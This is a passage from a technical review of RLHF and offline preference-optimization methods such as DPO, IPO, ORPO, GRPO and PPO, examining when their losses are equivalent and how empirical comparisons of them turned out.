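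Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a term to the RLHF objective that pushes $\delta$ above zero. They tested it with deliberately corrupted reference models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. At corruption levels of 20%, 30% and 40%, DPO's win rates, corrected for answer length, were 17%, 15% and 16%, and CPO's were 28%, 27% and 24%. CPO's lead is evidence that a bad reference policy hurts DPO, but it doesn't show whether DPO and RLHF agree, because CPO aims at a different optimum. In theory, a weaker KL penalty also helps. In the two-response example, both methods make the better response more likely than the worse one when $\beta$ is below 0.5.

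## When two offline preference losses are the same loss

DPO and RLHF are different procedures that can share an optimum. Two offline losses can be much more alike, because many compute the same number from a preference pair and differ only in the function they apply to it.

### One margin and several functions

That number is the margin, the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses:

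$$\rho_\theta = h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)$$

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that DPO, IPO and SLiC all minimize the average of $f(\beta\rho_\theta)$, each with a different function $f$. For SLiC, $f$ is a hinge loss.

| Method | $f(x)$ | Name in classification |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1 + e^{-x})$ | Logistic loss |
| IPO | $(x - 1)^2$ | Squared loss |
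| SLiC | $\max(0,\, 1 - x)$ | Hinge loss |

Here $\beta$ multiplies the margin. For IPO, $\beta = 2\tau$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The original SLiC also has a supervised term, which this version leaves out.

These three functions come from classification. A reward model predicts which of two responses won, and the obvious measure of its error is the number of wrong predictions. That count is a step function, which gradient descent cannot use, so statisticians have long replaced it with functions that are easier to optimize. Another such function is the exponential loss $e^{-x}$ from the boosting algorithm AdaBoost, which Tang and colleagues turned into a new preference loss by substituting the margin for $x$.

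They also proved a general version of DPO's link to RLHF. For any $f$ in the family, the policy that minimizes the preference loss is the KL-regularized optimum for a reward model trained with the same $f$. IPO therefore matches RLHF with a squared-loss reward model, and DPO matches RLHF with the usual logistic one. The theorem does not make IPO equivalent to DPO, because a different $f$ generally produces a different reward. The table shows the margin that minimizes each loss, for $\beta = 1$ and unlimited comparisons between two responses.

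| Comparisons won by $y_1$ | DPO | IPO | Hinge | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 73% | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 88% | 2.00 | 0.76 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 100% | ∞ | 1 | 1 or more | ∞ |

All four losses favor the response that wins more often, but by different amounts. Under the hinge loss, the amount is the same however strong the preference is, unless it is unanimous. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that when there are more than two responses and the preferences violate Bradley-Terry, IPO's optimum has an explicit formula but DPO's generally does not.

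Conversely, different losses can share an optimum. Tang and colleagues also list the Savage loss, $1/(1+e^x)^2$, which is not convex, although they describe the family as convex. For two responses, its minimum is at the log-odds of winning, as DPO's is. The exponential loss has its minimum at half the log-odds, so under Bradley-Terry it has the same optimum as DPO with $\beta$ doubled.

Close to the reference policy, most of the differences amount to a change of $\beta$. Tang and colleagues expanded $f$ around zero and found that every smooth member of the family behaves like IPO with $\beta$ multiplied by $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$. For DPO this factor is one half, so DPO needs about twice IPO's $\beta$ for the same effect. This is consistent with the 60% row of the table, where DPO's margin is twice IPO's.

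They tested this in 2024 by training small T5 models to summarize text, with an 11-billion-parameter model supplying the preferences and judging the results. Across a sweep of $\beta$, the losses reached similar peak win rates at similar KL divergences. The squared loss did best at a $\beta$ of about 1 and most of the others at about 10. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but only by a factor of two. The gap may be larger because the best policies were too far from the reference policy for the expansion to hold.

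Near the reference policy, these losses penalize the average of $\rho^2$ over stored pairs. None of them contains the KL divergence, whose gradient is that of $\frac{1}{2}\rho^2$ averaged over pairs from the current policy. The two penalties can therefore differ once the policy has drifted away from the data.

### Opal's canonical forms

Gaikwad (2026), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, proposed a mechanical test for equivalence called Opal. It starts from a score for each response, takes the difference between two scores as the margin, and describes a loss as a sequence of three operations:

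- **Add** changes the margin by $\phi(y_w) - \phi(y_l)$, where $\phi$ is a function of one response. DPO's subtraction of the reference log-probability is an example.
- **Reweight** multiplies the margin by a weight.
- **Link** applies a function to the margin, such as the logistic loss.

A loss has a canonical form if every Add is a difference of this kind, every weight depends only on the prompt, and every Link is strictly monotone (always rising or always falling). Opal merges the operations of each type and shifts the scores to sum to zero, which doesn't change any margin. It then hashes the result and treats methods with the same hash as equivalent. If a condition fails, Opal returns a witness, a small example of the failure that anyone can check by hand.

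Gaikwad applied the test to 33 methods.

| Verdict | Methods |
|---|---|
| Same form as DPO | SPPO, Nash-MD, INPO, DNO, APO, RSO, XPO, cDPO, rDPO |
| Same form as one other method | SimPO with ORPO; IPO with IPO-MD |
| A form of its own | SLiC-HF, f-DPO, TDPO and eight others |
| No canonical form | GRPO, RLOO, KTO, WPO, BCO |
| Outside the framework | PPO, RTO, ReMax |

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) fails because it weights a response differently depending on whether it counts as a gain or a loss, so two pairs with the same prompt can have different weights. PPO doesn't use pairs. Gaikwad counts PPO, RTO and ReMax among eight "provably irreducible" methods, but also explains that these three fall outside the framework, so Opal's proofs don't apply to them.

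*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It presents DPO, IPO, GRPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO as special cases of one general objective, but its theorem covers only DPO, IPO and SLiC, and the theorem's general loss is Tang and colleagues' function of the margin. The other methods appear in a table of design choices. KTO does not need pairs, so it cannot be a special case of a loss on pairs.

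### What "equivalent" means in Opal

Gaikwad uses at least three definitions of equivalence, and no single one produces the published table. In the introduction, methods are equivalent if they produce the same preference ordering and the same best decisions. The proof of the main theorem compares only the centered scores, while the hash also includes the weight and the Link. DPO and IPO are equivalent under the first two definitions, since both use the same log-ratios. The hash separates them, but it should also separate SimPO from ORPO.

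SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token, and ORPO by the log-odds of the corresponding probability $P$. Log-odds rise with log-probability, so the two methods always rank a pair of responses in the same order, though the margins between the scores can differ in size.

| Average log-probabilities (chosen, rejected) | SimPO margin before scaling | ORPO margin |
|---|---|---|
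| −0.5, −1.0 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| −2.0, −2.6 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

SimPO gives the second pair the wider margin, and ORPO gives it to the first. No increasing link function can turn one set of margins into the other, because their order is reversed. The gradients differ as well. A small change in average log-probability changes the log-odds by $1/(1-P)$ times as much. In the first pair, this factor is 2.54 for the chosen response and 1.58 for the rejected one, whereas SimPO weights the two equally. The factor approaches 1 as responses become less probable, so the methods become more alike.

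Opal's descriptions also omit the target $\gamma$ from the published SimPO loss and the supervised term from the published ORPO loss. The supervised term depends only on the chosen response, so it is not a function of any margin.

Opal gives a canonical form to both IPO's squared loss and the hinge loss, although both should fail the condition that Links be strictly monotone. IPO's squared loss falls until the margin reaches its target and then rises, and the hinge loss is flat beyond a margin of 1.

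Gaikwad acknowledges that equivalent methods can have gradients of different sizes and can behave differently on finite data, but claims that they share an optimum and that their gradients always have the same sign. The logistic and exponential losses are a counterexample if equivalence ignores the Link. Suppose $y_1$ wins 73% of comparisons, $\beta = 1$, and the current margin is 0.8. The logistic loss then raises the margin toward 1.0, while the exponential loss lowers it toward 0.5.

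### SPPO and Nash-MD

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) trains in rounds. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes each round as sampling several responses per prompt from the current policy $\pi_t$, estimating how often each one wins, and fitting the next policy to these win rates. The original paper, *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), uses a squared loss to fit $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_t)$ to the win rate minus one half. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the policy moves in a round.

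If there is just one pair, the chosen response has a win rate of 1 and the rejected one has a win rate of 0. Write $A$ and $B$ for their values of $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_t)$. The loss is then

$$\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \left(B + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(A - B - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(A + B)^2$$

The first term on the right is half of IPO's loss, with $\pi_t$ as the reference policy. The second term penalizes the two log-ratios for rising or falling together. A loss that depends only on the margin cannot do this. For example, $(A, B) = (0.5, -0.5)$ and $(-0.5, -1.5)$ have the same margin, so DPO's loss is 0.31 for both, but SPPO's loss is 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second.

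*Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) also writes SPPO's loss as two separate squares, with an exact normalizing constant in place of the one half. *S-SPPO* (2026) likewise describes SPPO as regression on the win rate and contrasts it with methods that maximize a margin. Gaikwad gives SPPO the same margin as DPO "after simplification" but does not show the steps, and the published loss does not simplify to that margin.

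The optima differ too. In the three-response example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, DPO's optimum at $\beta = 1$ is (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). An exact first round of SPPO multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the response's win rate, which gives (0.43, 0.32, 0.26), the same as IPO's optimum at $\tau = 1$. Later rounds measure drift from the latest policy rather than the original one, so repeated rounds would eventually put all the probability on C.

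Nash-MD, from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), is further from DPO in form, and the published algorithm has no logistic loss on a fixed set of pairs. At each step, it mixes the current policy with the reference policy in a weighted geometric average, then moves toward responses that tend to beat this mixture. Its target is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat once the KL penalty is included. This target makes sense even when preferences form cycles. In the same example, with a penalty strength of 1, the equilibrium is also (0.43, 0.32, 0.26) to two decimal places.

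If Bradley-Terry holds, SPPO, Nash-MD and DPO rank responses in the same order, because a higher reward always means a higher win rate. IPO also ranks them in that order, yet Opal puts it in a different class. The problem also affects methods that don't come from game theory. For example, cDPO, which is in DPO's class, treats a fixed share of the labels as wrong. If that share is 10% and the labels are unanimous, cDPO's margin stops growing at $\beta\rho = \log 9$, about 2.2, whereas DPO's grows without limit.

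### ORPO as a modified ASFT

A more careful piece of algebra links ORPO to ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning), which raises the odds of the chosen response and lowers those of the rejected one in two separate terms. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, start from the fact that the logistic function turns log-odds back into a probability. With $P_w$ and $P_l$ as the length-normalized probabilities of the two responses, ASFT's preference term becomes

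$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}}^{\text{pref}} = -\log P_w - \log(1 - P_l)$$

ORPO applies the logistic function to the difference in log-odds. Writing this out as a fraction and taking the logarithm gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}^{\text{pref}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}}^{\text{pref}} + \log\big[P_w(1 - P_l) + P_l(1 - P_w)\big]$$

The expression in square brackets is at most 1, so its logarithm is never positive and ORPO's preference term never exceeds ASFT's. The same is true of the full losses, because both add the same supervised term. For the pair with average log-probabilities of −0.5 and −1.0, the preference terms are 0.32 for ORPO and 0.96 for ASFT.

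Gorbatovski and colleagues infer that minimizing ASFT's loss automatically minimizes ORPO's. This is true in the limit where ASFT's preference term reaches zero, but lowering that term doesn't always lower ORPO's. For example, if $P_w$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while $P_l$ rises from 0.01 to 0.2, ASFT's preference term falls from 2.31 to 0.92 and ORPO's rises from 0.09 to 0.22.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also point out that $-\log P_w$, the supervised loss on the chosen response, already appears in both preference terms, which might make a separate supervised term redundant. This is straightforward for ASFT, but in ORPO the extra logarithm can cancel most of $-\log P_w$. At the starting point above, for example, the chosen response has a probability of only 0.1, yet ORPO's preference term is close to zero. That term depends only on the gap in log-odds, whereas ASFT's depends on each response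 separately, which they call a pointwise loss.

### Is GRPO a form of DPO?

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, is a version of PPO without a critic. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the rest less likely.

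Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, studied tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. If a share $\hat p$ of the group is right, and we leave out clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO's update is

$$\sqrt{\hat p(1 - \hat p)}\;\big(\bar g^{+} - \bar g^{-}\big)$$

where $\bar g^+$ and $\bar g^-$ are the average gradients of the length-normalized log-probabilities of the right and wrong responses. The square root is the standard deviation of the rewards. As *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* also observes, a group teaches most when it is evenly split and nothing when it is unanimous. *SPS* (2026) has since adopted this form in work on exploration.

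With groups of two, only a group with one right and one wrong answer contributes, and the update is $\frac{1}{2}(g^+ - g^-)$. DPO's update for a pair is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho_\theta)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

GRPO and DPO both raise the probability of one response and lower that of the other. Wu and colleagues conclude that they "optimize the same underlying objective" and differ mainly in where their data come from. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) similarly includes a theorem that they are equivalent "up to positive weighting".

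The weights determine where training stops. The logistic and exponential losses also update each pair in the same direction and differ only in their positive weights, but when labels are split 73% to 27%, the logistic loss settles at a margin of 1.0 and the exponential loss at 0.5. Wu and colleagues' definition of a contrastive loss allows any coefficients on the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses, so it covers far more than DPO.

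Ignoring length normalization, two-sample GRPO performs gradient ascent on $p$, the policy's probability of answering correctly, as an ordinary policy gradient does. Exactly one of two samples is correct with probability $2p(1-p)$, and when this happens, the average of $g^+ - g^-$ is $\nabla p / (p(1-p))$. The product of these two quantities and the factor of one half is $\nabla p$. Wu and colleagues' Proposition 5.1 is consistent with this, since the expected advantage it derives is the reward minus $p$.

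When every correct answer beats every wrong one, DPO also pushes the probability of wrong answers toward zero, so DPO and GRPO have similar aims. Their results differ when preferences are mixed. Suppose a judge picks the winner of each pair in the three-response example and GRPO treats the verdict as a reward of 1 or 0. Without a KL penalty, the GRPO policy ends up always answering C, while DPO stops at probabilities of (0.18, 0.29, 0.53).

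In Opal's counterexample to equivalence, the weight on a pair of responses depends on which other responses are in the group, which never happens in DPO. Responses $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ have rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. The advantages of $a$ and $b$ differ by 2.0 when the group contains only those two, but by about 0.9 when it contains all four.

This does not refute the claim about two samples, because a group of two has no other responses. It does apply to larger groups, even when rewards are only right or wrong. The advantages of a right and a wrong answer differ by 2.0 in an evenly split group of 16 and by 4.1 if only one answer is right. Wu and colleagues' formula includes this dependence, but they do not count it as a difference in objective. Gaikwad cites them as having found that GRPO's normalization produces distinct behavior, which is nearly the reverse of their conclusion.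 GRPO can fail Opal's test, which is whether the weight on a pair is fixed, and still pass Wu and colleagues' test, which is whether the update raises good responses relative to bad ones. Neither result establishes whether GRPO and DPO reach the same policy.

Their experiments do not settle that either, because they compared GRPO with groups of 2 and 16 and never ran DPO. On mathematics problems, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, groups of two reached 98.1% of the average score of groups of 16, with one-eighth as many sampled responses and 21% of the training time. That percentage overstates how much of the improvement the smaller groups retained, because the models could already solve many of the problems. For one model on the MATH-500 benchmark, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 74.4% with groups of two and to 76.0% with groups of 16, so groups of two produced about 85% of the improvement.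 *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models and found that small groups did better when computing power was scarce and large ones did better when it was plentiful.

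## Head-to-head tests of PPO and DPO

Most head-to-head tests of PPO and DPO have had a winner, although the two would tie if both reached the optimum they share. DPO outperformed PPO in the 2023 paper that introduced it, but PPO did better in two larger comparisons in 2024. In 2025, a version of DPO that gathers new data during training, as PPO does, outperformed PPO.

### The DPO paper's own tests

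Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the most controlled one, GPT-2 Large received the first two to eight tokens of a movie review and had to continue it in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. For each of 25,000 openings, they sampled four continuations and formed all six pairs, marking the higher-scoring one in each pair as chosen. They trained DPO with four values of $\beta$ between 0.05 and 5, and PPO with four KL targets between 3 and 12. Every 100 steps, they measured each policy's reward and its KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence.

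One version of PPO learned a reward model from the pairs. Two others used the true reward, the classifier's score, directly: an off-the-shelf implementation, and one with normalized rewards and further tuning. DPO outperformed all three. The result for PPO with the true reward is the most informative, because reward-model errors cannot explain why it fell short of the optimum, so the shortfall must have come from the optimization. DPO's success doesn't follow from the theory either, because the higher-scoring continuation was always labeled as preferred, and the DPO loss has no finite optimum when the labels always go one way.

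The second task was to summarize Reddit posts, using human preferences that an earlier team had collected. DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO won 57%. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell less. Rafailov and colleagues barely tuned DPO's $\beta$ for this task, so it may have been able to do better.

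Rafailov and colleagues also had people compare the two methods' summaries directly, and people chose DPO's 58% of the time. With 272 responses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 64%. When GPT-4 made the same comparison, DPO won 47% of the time with a prompt that considered only how well a summary covered the important points, and 54% with a prompt that also considered concision. They used the second prompt for their main results because its win rates were closer to the human ones. The seven-point difference between the prompts is larger than DPO's four-point lead over PPO when each was compared with human-written summaries.

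The same policies also summarized news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. Against the reference summaries, DPO won 36% of comparisons and PPO won 26%. The gap is bigger than on Reddit and is evidence against the idea that a separate reward model helps a policy generalize, at least for this PPO run.

The third task was dialogue, on HH-RLHF, a set of 170,000 conversations in which people marked the more helpful or less harmful of two responses from an AI assistant. Rafailov and colleagues had no working PPO model for this task. They tried a publicly released one, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model they used for DPO. Instead, they sampled 128 responses to each prompt from a supervised model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did as well as this method or slightly better. They called the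 method a "rough proxy for PPO-level performance", partly because of the summarization result and partly because PPO and DPO "optimize the same reward function". In giving the second reason, they assumed much of what a direct test would have checked. The dialogue result is good evidence for DPO as a method that takes little compute, but it doesn't show much about how DPO compares with PPO.

### PPO after more tuning

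Xu and colleagues tried to explain why DPO led academic benchmarks while ChatGPT and Claude used PPO. In addition to proving that DPO has extra minimizers, they tested both methods on dialogue, safety and programming.

The dialogue test used Meta's Llama 2 7B, trained on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared responses to 100 randomly chosen queries, judging each pair twice with the order reversed, and a change of verdict counted as a tie. PPO won 42, DPO won 30, and 28 were ties. With a sample this small, a split of the 72 decided queries at least this uneven would occur about one time in five even if PPO and DPO were equally good. But other measurements also favored PPO. Human raters, with four people judging each pair, preferred PPO 45% of the time and DPO 29%. A reward model not used in training gave average scores of 0.718 to PPO, 0.611 to DPO and 0.532 to the SFT model.

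Xu and colleagues also ran an iterative version of DPO. In each round, the current model generates new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. Iterative DPO's reward of 0.678 was closer to PPO's than to ordinary DPO's, and GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses to its responses by only 36 to 28, with 36 ties.

DPO was tuned lightly. The batch size was swept, the learning rate was kept at one value, and three values of $\beta$ gave rewards between 0.597 and 0.611. PPO was more sensitive to its KL coefficient. Its reward was 0.720 at a coefficient of 0.05 and 0.629 at 0.2, which is below iterative DPO and barely above ordinary DPO. A comparison that used only 0.2 would therefore have shown PPO and ordinary DPO nearly tied.

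Zeng and colleagues, who include Stefano Ermon, one of DPO's inventors, reprinted the 42-to-30 result in October 2026 and concluded that reinforcement learning appears to be a necessary step in getting the most from language models. In their own experiments, they trained an ordinary reward model and a DPO policy on UltraFeedback, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model, then tested how often each gave the better of two responses a higher reward. The reward model did so 71.2% of the time and DPO's implicit reward only 51.2%, about as good as guessing. Both would imply the same preferences at the shared optimum, so at least one of these models was far from it.

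### Safety results that depend on the training pairs

The safety test used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues treated the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. In their main results for Llama 2, 99.5% of PPO's responses were safe, compared with 95.8% of DPO's, and PPO's were much more helpful. But they had trained that DPO model on filtered data and the PPO model on all the pairs. The rows below compare models trained on data filtered the same way. Helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset.

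| Training pairs | PPO helpfulness | PPO safe | DPO helpfulness | DPO safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.69 | 99.5% | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 5.88 | 92.6% | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| Only pairs of one safe and one unsafe response | −8.04 | 94.9% | −2.86 | 95.8% |

PPO is clearly better on the full data, but DPO is slightly safer and considerably more helpful when every pair contrasts a safe response with an unsafe one. Trained only on such pairs, the reward model scored safety alone, and PPO learned to refuse many questions. The comparison is still imperfect, because the DPO runs in the table started from a model with extra fine-tuning on safe responses and the PPO runs apparently did not. Without that fine-tuning, DPO's safety rate on the full data was 55.4%.

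Iterative DPO reached 99.9% safety by its fourth round, but its helpfulness stayed at about −3. Training on new responses therefore closed the safety gap with PPO but not the helpfulness gap, at least when this reward model labelled the pairs.

### Programming and the PPO ablation

PPO and DPO differed most on programming problems, where test cases show whether a program works. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, Xu and colleagues had each version of Code Llama 34B write 1,000 programs per problem, ran them on the public tests, and submitted ten to the hidden tests. The PPO model solved 22.4% of the problems, the SFT model 15.2%, the iterative DPO model 3.2%, and the ordinary DPO model none. After one epoch of training, the ordinary DPO model produced many meaningless snippets.

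PPO was weaker at first. The table shows its results as three techniques were added one after another. The APPS column gives the share of introductory problems that at least one of five programs solves, and the CodeContests column gives the share that at least one of 1,000 programs solves.

| Model | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
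| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| With advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

PPO computes each advantage relative to the critic's estimate, and normalization puts the advantages in a batch on a common scale so that a few extreme rewards don't dominate the update. A larger batch reduces noise in the gradient. The moving reference model slowly follows the policy, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy close to its starting point.

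Iterative DPO scored 34.2% on the same APPS problems, 16 points above the basic PPO and 10 points below the final version. The team, model and data were the same in both comparisons, and only the quality of the PPO implementation differed. On dialogue, even the basic PPO had a reward of 0.706, well above DPO's 0.611, and the three techniques together added just 0.012. A poor PPO implementation can therefore explain some of the wins reported for DPO, but it is a weaker explanation on tasks like dialogue, where even basic PPO works well.

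PPO's advantage over SFT also depended on model size. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, even the full PPO recipe scored 29.4% on introductory APPS problems, slightly below the SFT model's 30.0%. PPO beat SFT by about 3 points at 13 billion parameters and 6 points at 34 billion. Iterative DPO scored below SFT at all three sizes.

### What the code tests leave open

These results show that PPO was the better way to train the larger models on test cases. They don't test the claim that DPO and RLHF share an optimum, because that claim compares two ways of using the same preference pairs. On the programming problems, PPO's reward came from the test cases instead of a reward model fitted to preference pairs. A program earned 10 points if it passed every test and 0 otherwise, and any new program PPO wrote could be scored this way.

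Ordinary DPO trained only on the correct and incorrect programs already in CodeContests, which may have been unlike anything Code Llama would write. DPO's loss can fall even as both programs in a pair become less likely and other text, including nonsense, becomes more likely. This would be consistent with the meaningless snippets, although Xu and colleagues did not test it directly. They did find that DPO's results depended heavily on the model it started from. On APPS with the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO solved 12.8% of problems when it started from a model fine-tuned on similar programs and 0.24% when it started from the pretrained one. PPO solved 15.1% and 13.8% from the same two starting points.

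Iterative DPO on APPS is a closer comparison because its labels also came from test cases. The model wrote five programs per problem, and if all five failed, a correct solution from the dataset was used as the chosen response. But the two methods received different amounts of information. PPO trained for 16 epochs and kept testing new programs, while DPO trained for one epoch because it was making the model worse.

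The objectives also differed. With a reward of 10 and a KL coefficient of 0.1, the exact optimum multiplies the odds of a passing program against a failing one by $e^{100}$, so the KL penalty barely affects the balance between them. PPO's best scores on code came from runs with a moving reference policy, which weakened the penalty further, whereas the equivalence proof assumes a fixed reference.

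### One model and five matched datasets

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, came closer to testing the original claim. They started both methods from the same SFT model, Tülu 2 13B, which builds on Llama 2. For each of five preference datasets, they trained DPO on the pairs, fitted a reward model to the same pairs, and ran PPO with prompts from that dataset. They capped each dataset at 60,908 pairs (one had only 20,465) and scored the models on 11 benchmarks in six categories.

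Both methods received some tuning in pilot runs on two of the datasets. These runs covered three values of $\beta$ and three learning rates for DPO, and four KL coefficients, several batch arrangements and up to three epochs for PPO. The main comparison used the best settings. The table gives PPO's score minus DPO's, leaving out factual knowledge and instruction following, where the average differences were only −0.1 and +0.1.

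| Preference data | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
| Average | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.7 |

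PPO scored higher than DPO overall on all five datasets, and Ivison and colleagues report that its average lead of 0.7 points is statistically significant. PPO led in coding on every dataset, but its advantage in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have favored more toxic responses. Training on that data lowered the safety score from the SFT model's 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO was slightly behind in safety on average. PPO was also less truthful on every dataset except UltraFeedback.

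PPO-trained models were much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics and logic problems, even without an example in the prompt. This may explain some of the reasoning gains. An offline loss can directly reweight only the answer styles in its preference pairs, whereas PPO can reinforce a useful style that appears in its own samples.

The choice of data had a larger effect than the choice of algorithm. In a separate experiment, Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on 14 preference datasets. The overall average ranged from 51.5 with Chatbot Arena 2024 to 61.0 with UltraFeedback, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model. That range overstates the effect a little, because it compares the best and worst of 14 datasets and the low end reflects a collapse in safety. Without the two Chatbot Arena datasets, the scores still range from 56.2 to 61.0. The difference was smaller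 between two versions of UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had rated each response both overall and on separate qualities such as helpfulness. Choosing the winner by the average of the separate ratings instead of the overall rating raised DPO's score from 60.3 to 61.0, a gain as large as PPO's average lead over DPO.

Improving PPO's reward model and its unlabelled prompts had mixed results. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion one raised the overall score from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because of a five-point gain on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the larger reward model was combined with training prompts from GSM8K, accuracy on that benchmark reached 62%, compared with 46% for the SFT model. Yet a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on more data led to a slightly worse policy than the original did, even though it scored 79.8 on a reward-model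 benchmark and the original scored 61.0.

Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3 8B, using the same hyperparameters. DPO scored 64.1 and PPO scored 64.9, or 65.8 with the larger reward model. They write that DPO performed better than PPO, but this is probably a mistake, since PPO scored higher with both reward models.

The study did not give PPO and DPO equal compute. Sampling responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time, while DPO does not sample responses during training. A developer with a fixed budget might gain more by using DPO and spending the savings on better preference data, but the study did not test this.

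### Seventeen algorithms and an online DPO

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. They trained Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma on Reddit summarization and HH-RLHF, with a reward model of the same size. For summarization, they also tried a rule-based reward that combined word overlap with a length penalty. Each algorithm had the same compute budget and a grid of three values for each of three hyperparameters. They then used a 7-billion-parameter Gemma to compare the best runs' answers with the SFT model's on 200 prompts.

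| Method | Win rate, summarization | Win rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, raises the probability of sampled responses in proportion to their reward. With a baseline, it first subtracts the expected reward from each response's reward. Best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several samples. Spangher and colleagues list DPO and IPO among the consistently best algorithms. The table supports this for DPO but only partly for IPO, which did well on summarization and barely beat the SFT model on dialogue.

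The DPO in this ranking collected new preferences during training, as PPO collects new rewards, whereas the version that Rafailov and colleagues introduced trains offline. Its 10- or 11-point lead over PPO is therefore evidence about an online method with DPO's loss, and it doesn't contradict the 2024 studies in which PPO beat DPO on stored pairs. Spangher and colleagues group DPO with REINFORCE because both make direct updates without PPO's extra restraints. In their view, PPO does worse because its clip and the KL penalty both restrain its updates.

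Another explanation is that PPO was again undertuned. The sweep varied its learning rate, KL weight and sampling temperature. It did not vary advantage normalization, batch size or the reference policy, the three things that raised PPO from 18.0% to 44.4% in the APPS experiments. But those techniques made little difference on HH-RLHF, one of the two tasks here. DPO might also have done better with a lower learning rate, since its best one was the lowest in the stated grid on every task. The judge's accuracy was 70%, which makes small differences in the table hard to interpret.

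Spangher and colleagues' best DPO runs on summarization set $\beta$ to zero, which would make the standard DPO loss a constant and leave the model nothing to learn. They describe $\beta$ as a weight for staying close to the SFT model, but it must enter their loss differently than in standard DPO. Their recommended values therefore can't be copied directly into an ordinary DPO implementation.

### Developers' choices

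Developers have to weigh quality against the cost and difficulty of training, and by 2024 they had made different choices. OpenAI and Anthropic were using PPO, while well-known open models such as Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct were trained with DPO. *Tulu 3* (2024), a detailed account of how the Allen Institute for AI trained its open models, describes trials of PPO, DPO and several DPO variants. The developers used DPO for the preference stage, although researchers at the same institute had recommended PPO a few months earlier. They may have chosen DPO because it needs no sampling and PPO's lead was less than one point, but other considerations may have mattered too.

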